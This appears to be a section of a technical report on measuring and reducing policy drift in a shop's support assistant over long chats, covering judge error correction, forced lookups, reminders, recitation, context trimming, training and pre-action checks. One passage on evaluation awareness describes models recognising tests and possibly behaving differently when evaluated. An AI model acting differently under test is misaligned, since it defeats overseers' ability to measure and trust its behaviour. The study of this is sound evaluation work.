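Most of the planted values are numbers, dates or prices, so a short program can score the replies. It should accept "twenty-three days" as well as "23 days", and the correct deadline if the assistant gives a date instead. A reply such as "It's 23 days, but day 30 should be fine" would wrongly pass, so a person should read any reply that mentions more than one value.

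Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract the relevant facts from each reply, then applied fixed rules to reach a verdict. The verdicts from two different extraction models agreed in 92 to 96 per cent of cases, and verdicts matched human judgements in 88 to 90 per cent. Extracting the number of days from a reply should be easier than extracting facts from the open-ended advice in that study.

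Questions whose answer isn't a single value, such as whether the shop accepts opened software, may need a language model to judge the replies. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested such a judge on a university assistant that answers questions about postponing exams. GPT-5.4 and three people graded 43 answers for correctness from 0 to 2. The people's average was 1.24 and the judge's was 1.44. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.14, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

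When the researchers ran the same assistant model at full precision on another service, the human graders' average score rose to 1.43, but the judge recorded a much smaller improvement. This discrepancy matters because a drift test depends on measuring the difference between two conditions. All three human graders gave the same correctness grade to only 56 per cent of the original answers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's errors distort a score:

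judged rate = true rate × (a + r − 1) + (1 − r)

Here a is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In their example, a = 0.9 and r = 0.7. With that judge, the shop's true follow rates of 95 and 86 per cent would be measured as 87 and about 82 per cent, so the measured drop would be 5.4 points instead of 9.

If a judge's biases stay the same, the constant at the end of the formula cancels in a comparison, but the measured drop is still 40 per cent too small. Kaplan's argument that such biases cancel is therefore only partly right. A team can correct the error by having people label some of the same answers, estimating a and r, and solving the formula for the true rate. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels were enough for an interval 10 points wide, provided the judge had graded a very large number of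 answers.

The judge's errors may also change with the length of the chat. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, found that an identical weak reply received a lower score when the judge saw it after a better-written conversation. The shop's judge should therefore see only the policy, the question and the facts it needs to grade the answer, not the sixty earlier exchanges. The team should also compare the judge's grades with human grades separately for short and long chats.

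Adding more judges may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one specialised grading model was confidently wrong on 84 items, and the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

A pass mark needs a similar correction. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the acceptable failure rate for the judge's known errors. If the shop tolerates failures in 2 per cent of answers, and its judge flags 90 per cent of real failures and 5 per cent of good answers, the shop should expect flags on 0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 98 = 6.7 per cent of answers at that limit. A flag rate of 6 per cent would therefore be acceptable, even though it is three times the tolerated failure rate.

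### Finding where each failure began

Notre Dame's guidance calls the cause of each failure the most useful thing to record, because it tells the team who has to fix it. For a drift test, the log sorts wrong answers into three groups:

| Current policy in the model's input? | What else the log contains | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | No search for the policy | Not looked up |
| No | A search that returned something else, or software that removed or never added the text | Missing from the input |
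| Yes | An answer that doesn't match the policy | Present but not used |

Before recording a missing lookup as a fault, the team should check whether the input already contains the returns page, because the assistant wouldn't need to search for it again. For answers in the last group, if the assistant took the figure of 23 days from the policy but counted from the wrong date, it did use the text, and the team should record a calculation error instead.

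Search results should be scored separately. Farinas and colleagues had three people mark which passages answered each question, without telling them what the search had returned. The search placed a correct passage first for 67 per cent of the 36 answerable questions and among the top six for 89 per cent. The top-six figure is weaker evidence of a good search because the collection had only ten passages, and six chosen at random would have included a correct one 73 per cent of the time. A shop with only a dozen help pages should therefore check how often the first result is correct.

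Splitting the errors by whether a lookup happened can change what a team decides to fix. Suppose that after long filler, the assistant skips the lookup for 20 per cent of answers and gets half of those wrong. It gets 2 per cent of the rest wrong:

total error rate = 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 2% = 10% + 1.6% = 11.6%

Skipped lookups account for about 86 per cent of the errors. Even if the assistant made no mistakes in using the pages it found, the error rate would only fall to 10 per cent.

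Splitting the results from short chats in the same way shows what the longer conversation changed. If the assistant skipped only 5 per cent of lookups in those chats, and the error rate in each group were the same, the overall error rate would be 4.4 per cent. The entire rise to 11.6 per cent would then come from skipping more lookups, not from using the policy less well.

The assistant may skip lookups on questions that are harder for other reasons, so this calculation doesn't prove that a lookup would have prevented the errors. To check, the team can replay those conversations with the correct page already in the input and count how many answers become right.

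### Objections to the test

Even filler from real chats is artificial once someone has cut it up and attached a new question. A real customer might build up to the question, or mention the lamp they want to return several times before asking. The shop can compare its results with a sample of complete, unedited chats that ended in a policy question. It can't tell from those chats what caused an error, because the customers and their questions all differ. But if errors are common in the test and rare in the real chats, the filler is probably causing them.

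Sixty exchanges may also be far longer than most of the shop's conversations, so the team should weight its results by how often each length occurs. Suppose 90 per cent of policy questions come early in a chat, with an error rate of 2 per cent. Another 9 per cent come after about thirty exchanges, with a rate of 5 per cent, and 1 per cent come after sixty, with a rate of 15 per cent. The overall error rate is 2.4 per cent, and questions after sixty exchanges contribute only 0.15 points of it. Fixing the early errors would help more customers, although the few people in very long chats may have the most complicated problems.

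A model might also recognise the test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal states of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones to some extent. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the clues include rigid formatting, made-up names and questions from well-known tests. Asking ordinary questions after real customer messages avoids most of these clues.

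An assistant that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its answers. In Kaplan's experiments, behaviour shifted at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, although Kaplan doesn't rule out an effect. Recognition matters to a measurement of drift mainly if it differs between the short and long conversations. For example, the assistant might recognise the test more easily in a long conversation if sixty exchanges of clumsy filler ended abruptly in a question about returns.

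The most serious limitation is that results go out of date. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Changing the shop's system prompt, search tool or compaction could also alter the follow rate.

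The team should repeat the full test after any such change and run a smaller one regularly to catch unannounced changes. arc42's example specifies a weekly check of at least 500 question-and-answer pairs, which a small shop may not manage. A weekly run of 50 long-chat swaps takes less work and would catch a sudden breakdown, but it could easily miss a slow decline, because even a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

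## Changes to the assistant that keep answers tied to the policy

If the swaps show that the shop's assistant drifts, the team can change what the model receives, retrain the model, or check its replies before customers see them. The team can then repeat the test in short and long chats to see whether the change reduced the drift. Suppose the follow rate was 95 per cent without filler and 86 per cent with it. A change that raises these rates to 98 and 89 per cent helps customers, but the 9-point drift remains. Raising only the second rate, to 94 per cent, would remove most of the drift.

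### Forced lookups and fixed answers

An assistant that decides when to search may skip the search late in a chat. To prevent this, the company's software can run a search whenever a customer asks about a policy and put the current policy page next to the question. In the earlier invented example, where skipped searches raised the error rate to 11.6 per cent, the rate would fall to 2 per cent if the forced searches worked as well as the ones the assistant chose to run.

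If the software searches before every message, it doesn't need to recognise policy questions, but the searches add a lot of text. Sixty copies of a 400-token returns page come to 24,000 tokens, twice the length of the chat. The software should delete each copy after the reply, which also keeps old and new versions from appearing together. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, one copy costs about 0.4 cents.

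A forced lookup can't help if the search returns the wrong page. Even the best model in the EnterpriseRAG test answered about 57 per cent of the time when its documents were insufficient. At that rate, if the shop's search returned the wrong page for 10 per cent of policy questions, nearly 6 per cent of all its policy questions would get an unsupported answer. A shop with only a few policies can skip the search by having its software sort each question into a category, such as returns or delivery, and load the page for that category. The remaining errors are then sorting errors, which are easy to count.

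A fresh copy of the policy doesn't remove every effect of length. Du and colleagues still found an effect when they placed the evidence right next to the question, after thousands of tokens of whitespace.

For the most common questions, the company can send approved text instead of an answer written by the model. For example, when the software detects a question about the returns period, it sends "You can return items within 23 days of delivery." Nothing earlier in the chat can change that text. But the software can misidentify the question, and the fixed text won't help a customer who asks whether a late sale item still qualifies. If the software recognised 90 per cent of policy questions and always sent the right text, and the model followed the policy in 86 per cent of the rest, the overall follow rate would be 98.6 per cent.

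When fixed text includes a number from the policy, the software should fill in that number from the policy page. If someone typed "23" into the approved sentence by hand, the answer will still be 23 after a policy swap changes the returns page to 41 days, and the follow rate for that question will be zero. The company would also have two texts that can contradict each other, the problem that brought Air Canada before a tribunal.

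### Reminders

When the policy is at the top of the context, the software can repeat it just before the customer's question, along with the instruction that gives it authority. The best recent evidence on reminders comes from the student role-play by Leins and colleagues. Judges scored how visible the student's assigned ADHD symptoms were, from 0 to 54. Leins and colleagues compared a two-sentence reminder with a restatement of the whole role, and they gave each one either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved too far from its starting point. In a fifth version, a separate model wrote a short correction of whatever the "student" was getting wrong.

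| Reminder in Leins and colleagues' study | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after measured drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole role, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole role, after measured drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after measured drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

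Sending reminders only after drift appeared had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it led to more reminders, typically four or five per conversation instead of three. It also can only react once the behaviour has changed. A shop can use a simpler trigger, a customer asking about a policy, because that is the only time the reminder matters.

Each reminder was present for only one reply, and its effect seems to have worn off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points across the intervals with a restatement of the whole role and fell by 5.2 across the others. Those other intervals include the start of the conversation, when scores were falling in every version. A reminder every twenty exchanges might therefore have little effect on an answer ten exchanges later.

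The specific correction worked best, but the study doesn't show why, because that correction both had different content and used fresh measurements of the student's behaviour. It also needed four models to rate the conversation and a fifth to write the correction. A shop could imitate it only with a checker that already had the right answer, in which case the shop might as well give the assistant the policy. The percentages also don't predict how often an assistant would follow a policy, because a role has to show in every reply and a returns period matters in only one.

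### Strengthening an instruction inside the model

*DIAL* (2026) describes an alternative to reminders. Instead of repeating an instruction, the method amplifies the difference it makes to the model's predictions:

new probability ∝ (probability without the instruction)^(1 − α) × (probability with it)^α

With α at 1, this is an ordinary prompt. Values above 1 strengthen the instruction's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the returns page is in the context and the model would answer "30" 60 per cent of the time and "23" 40 per cent. Adding the instruction to follow the page raises the chance of "23" to 80 per cent, and setting α to 2 raises it to 96 per cent.

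Computing both predictions for every token is slow, so the researchers trained a small add-on to imitate the result. The add-on processes the instruction again at each token and adjusts the model's internal state, however long the conversation is. They trained it on single replies, but report that it also outperforms a one-time instruction in multi-turn conversations.

The add-on, applied to an ordinary prompt at α = 1, improved the scores of five of six small open models on 541 single requests with instructions that a program can check. Ministral-8B's score rose from 53.4 to 65.1 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell slightly. Only three of the five improvements were clearly larger than chance.

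The add-on is a poor way to deliver the policy. When the researchers removed the instruction from Gemma-2-9B's prompt and supplied it only through the add-on, at α = 2, the model followed 73.1 per cent of instructions about the whole reply, such as its format or length. It followed only 48.5 per cent of instructions about particular words or positions, compared with 78.6 per cent when the instruction was in the prompt. "23 days" is a detail of this second kind, so the page should stay in the context, and the add-on could strengthen the instruction to follow it.

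With the add-on, the model keeps 96 to 99 per cent of its usual output speed, but its replies become less coherent. In tests of personality instructions, combining the add-on with the prompt at α = 1 lowered Gemma's coherence score from 84.2 to 78.5 out of 100. The company also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't use the add-on with models it can only reach through a provider.

### Reciting before answering

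Du and colleagues' remedy uses two requests. The first contains the whole context and an instruction to copy out the relevant text. The second contains only that text and the question, so the model answers as if the chat had just begun.

The method raised Mistral-7B's score on school maths from 41.6 to 69.1 per cent with 15,000 tokens of essays as filler, about the length of the shop's chat. It also raised the score without filler, from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent, so part of the gain is unrelated to length. The filler lowered the score by 29 points without the method and by 7 with it. GPT-4o, which was already good at finding answers in long texts, gained at most 4 points on two sets of questions, and on one of them it gained nothing at the longest length.

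The method only works if the model copies the right text. On those two sets of questions, Du and colleagues left out the small open models because their copying errors made their results worse than when they answered directly. In a support chat, the model could copy the customer's "It's 30 days, right?" instead of the returns page, and the second request would not include the 23-day limit. A shop can avoid this by having its software insert the page into the second request. The model would then only need to pick out facts about the customer, such as the delivery date.

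The second request might be 500 tokens long and cost half a cent at GPT-6 Astra's price, compared with about 14 cents for the first. The extra request also makes the customer wait longer. Recitation should help most with questions that need a calculation, so the team should compare follow rates for "How long do I have?" and "What's the last day I can send this back?"

### Trimming and summarising the conversation

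Removing old conversation shortens the context and can remove competing sources, such as the assistant's earlier guess of 30 days, but it can also remove the policy itself. Two recent studies reached nearly opposite results, mostly because they removed different things.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps standing instructions in a separate memory. A small classifier checks each user message for instructions that apply to all later replies, such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words", and the system puts these at the start of every request. The system selects other exchanges by their similarity to the latest question. It includes very similar ones in full, compresses the assistant's reply in moderately similar ones, and leaves out the rest.

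On a test of following an instruction from early in the conversation, Mistral-7B scored 5.76 with the full history and 8.18 with this system. Without the separate memory, the score fell to 1.95. The similarity search left the instruction out because instructions about length or format rarely resemble the next question. It can miss the instruction to take policy answers from the returns page for the same reason.

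In conversations of more than 60 turns, a GPT-4 judge rated the replies 7.36 out of 10 with the system, 6.32 with the full history, 5.03 with only the last five exchanges, and 1.49 with a running summary. The average time per reply fell from 27 seconds with the full history to 9 seconds with the system. In two-turn conversations, the system made no real difference to quality.

Hong and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also trained Mistral on 40,000 conversations to use the compressed replies, and that training may account for some of the gain. Their classifier missed about one in ten standing instructions. A shop doesn't need the classifier, because it already knows which instructions must stay. Using it would also be risky, because it could add a customer's message, such as "From now on, assume I have 30 days", to the permanent memory.

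*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested trimming on customer service work. In 19 tasks from τ²-bench, an agent fixes a caller's phone problem with the help of diagnostic tools. The researchers ran each task three times with each model and edited the context in several ways. The figures are success rates:

| Context in the τ²-bench test | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
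|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full conversation | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| All assistant messages removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full conversation plus an analysis of errors | 47.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| Rebuilt from a list of requirements and correct work | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Rewritten by a model | 47.4% | 57.9% | 66.7% |

Removing the assistant's messages also removed the results of its tool calls, so the assistant repeated the same lookups until it reached the step limit. No other edit did better than keeping the full conversation. The rebuilt version did worse, but with so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

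The same paper reports the reverse for database queries in which the user's messages contained the whole task. On 107 conversations, removing the assistant's messages raised accuracy from 56.1 to 69.2 per cent, and rebuilding the context raised it to 75.7 per cent. This fits the replay studies, where removing earlier replies helped on some tasks and harmed others. If a shop removed the assistant's messages, it would keep a policy in the system prompt but lose a page fetched by a lookup.

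A faithful summary also preserves mistakes. When the researchers asked a model to condense the database conversations without asking it to look for errors, it did not point out an assistant error in any of its 340 summaries. Accuracy was no better with the summaries than with the full history. In the shop's chat, a summary could record an early guess as "Customer has 30 days to return the item", with nothing to show that it was a guess.

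Asking the summariser to judge the earlier replies may not solve this. To rebuild the contexts, the researchers first had a separate model list the user's requirements from the user's messages alone. In a version that added this model's analysis to the conversation, accuracy on a set of hard maths problems fell from 80 to 40 per cent when the model could also see the assistant's replies. Telling it to ignore the replies did not bring accuracy back to 80 per cent.

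Read cautiously, both studies suggest that a shop can trim small talk but should keep its instructions, the policy page and other tool results word for word. Neither study tested exactly that combination. Mittal also found that shortening an agent's own work history made its decline steeper, which is another reason for caution.

The team should test compaction separately under each version of the policy, because a summary written under the 23-day version may contain "23". It can then run another test in which the policy changes after the summary is written. If the page now lists 41 days and the assistant still answers 23, the assistant is using the summary as its source instead of the page.

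### Training on long and short versions of the same task

Most of the remedies so far need no training. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained models to give the same answer whether information arrives all at once or over several turns. Their method, canonical-context on-policy distillation, uses two copies of one model. A fixed copy receives the complete task in a single prompt, and the copy in training receives it piece by piece, with its own earlier replies in between. After the last piece, the second copy writes an answer, and training reduces the gap between the two copies' predictions at each token of it:

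loss = average KL divergence between the prediction given the conversation and the prediction given the complete prompt

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 pairs of maths conversations and complete prompts. Its multi-turn maths accuracy rose from 65.9 to 82.5 per cent, and its single-prompt accuracy stayed at 90.2 per cent. Its average multi-turn score on five other kinds of task, including programming and summarising, rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Other models gained less on maths, with Qwen3-4B improving by 1.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 7.

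A stress test comes closer to the shop's rival sources. The researchers added a wrong answer to complete maths problems, either as an earlier solution from the assistant or as a hint from the user:

| Maths problem in Lin and colleagues' stress test | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| No wrong answer added | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Wrong solution from the assistant | 33.0% | 89.3% |
| Wrong hint from the user | 63.1% | 88.3% |

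These effects are large, but a maths problem contains everything needed to show that a hint is wrong. Whether a customer's "30 days" is wrong depends on which text has authority, and the training didn't cover that. It taught the model to rely on what the user had said, which a support assistant must sometimes disregard. Lin and colleagues also note that their conversations lacked irrelevant side information, so the study doesn't test the effect of unrelated conversation.

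A company could build training pairs for its own problem. The fixed copy would receive the policy and the question, and the copy in training would receive the same two texts with sixty exchanges of small talk between them. The returns period should vary from pair to pair, because a model trained only on 23 days might learn the number and keep giving it after the policy changed. The test would need values and policies that didn't appear in training.

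Training can't correct an error that the fixed copy also makes. If the assistant wrongly answers "30 days" in a short chat, it will learn to give the same answer in a long one, and the drift will disappear while customers still get the wrong answer. The company also needs a model it can retrain, and would have to repeat the training when it switched to a new one.

### Checks before an answer or action takes effect

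In PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues' system for guiding agents through a company's procedures, a language model first turns the written policy into a flowchart, which in their experiments the researchers then checked by hand. During the conversation, the system works as follows:

1. Each time the customer writes, a second model compares the conversation with the flowchart and finds the first step the agent hasn't completed.
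2. It tells the agent what to do next.
3. If the agent tries to change a record too early, such as an order or a booking, the software blocks the attempt and the second model issues a correction.

The software blocks only one attempt per customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again will succeed.

Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on three kinds of customer service work from τ²-bench, four times per task. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded all four times:

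| System in Kang and colleagues' test | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No checks | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| Checks only before changes to records | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The average across the three domains rose from 42 to 62 per cent, mostly because of telecom. About half of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5 per cent in the other two domains. The gain in retail, the most relevant domain for a shop, could be due to chance.

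When the agent had the flowchart but not the second model, its success rate on a set of 40 retail tasks fell from 57.5 to 35 per cent. With PolicyGuide, simulated airline customers who made false claims about their eligibility got a forbidden change in 8.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent without checks. The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation, or about $4,000 for a company that handles 10,000 conversations a month.

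These results are about actions that change records, and telling a customer "30 days" doesn't change one. PolicyGuide advises the agent before it replies, but doesn't check the finished reply. For plain policy answers, the shop could add a simpler check, in which a program compares any returns period in the draft with the policy page. If they differed, the program would send the draft back to the model to be rewritten or pass the question to a person. The program must read the current page, because a check against last year's would approve the old "14 days". It must also distinguish a returns period from a statement that a refund takes 14 days to arrive.

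With such a check in place, the team should measure the follow rate for both the drafts and the replies customers receive. The rate for replies might stay at 99 per cent while the rate for drafts falls from 95 to 86. Customers would still be getting answers that follow the policy, but the assistant would be drifting, and its answer to any question the check didn't cover could be wrong.

### Remedies for each place

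When the policy is in the system prompt, the first thing to try is repeating it next to the question, along with the instruction to follow it. This requires few resources and no access to the model's internals. Trimming small talk is also fairly safe in this case, because the software sends the system prompt with every request. DIAL's add-on and retraining make sense mainly for a company that runs its own open model and still sees drift after these changes.

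A policy page that the assistant fetched once and left in the conversation is the most likely to be lost in compaction. The software should either exempt the page from compaction or fetch it again when the customer asks about the policy. Fetching it again is better if the policy might change during a chat. Recitation is an option if the page must stay where it is, but only with a model that copies text reliably.

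If the assistant is supposed to look up the policy for each question, reminders and recitation don't help when it skips the search. The software should force the lookup, load the policy page by name where it can, and delete older copies of the page. Fixed answers suit the few questions that customers ask most often, and checking the assistant's draft catches some of the remaining errors. When the search returns the wrong page, the assistant should be able to say that it can't find the policy and transfer the customer to a person.
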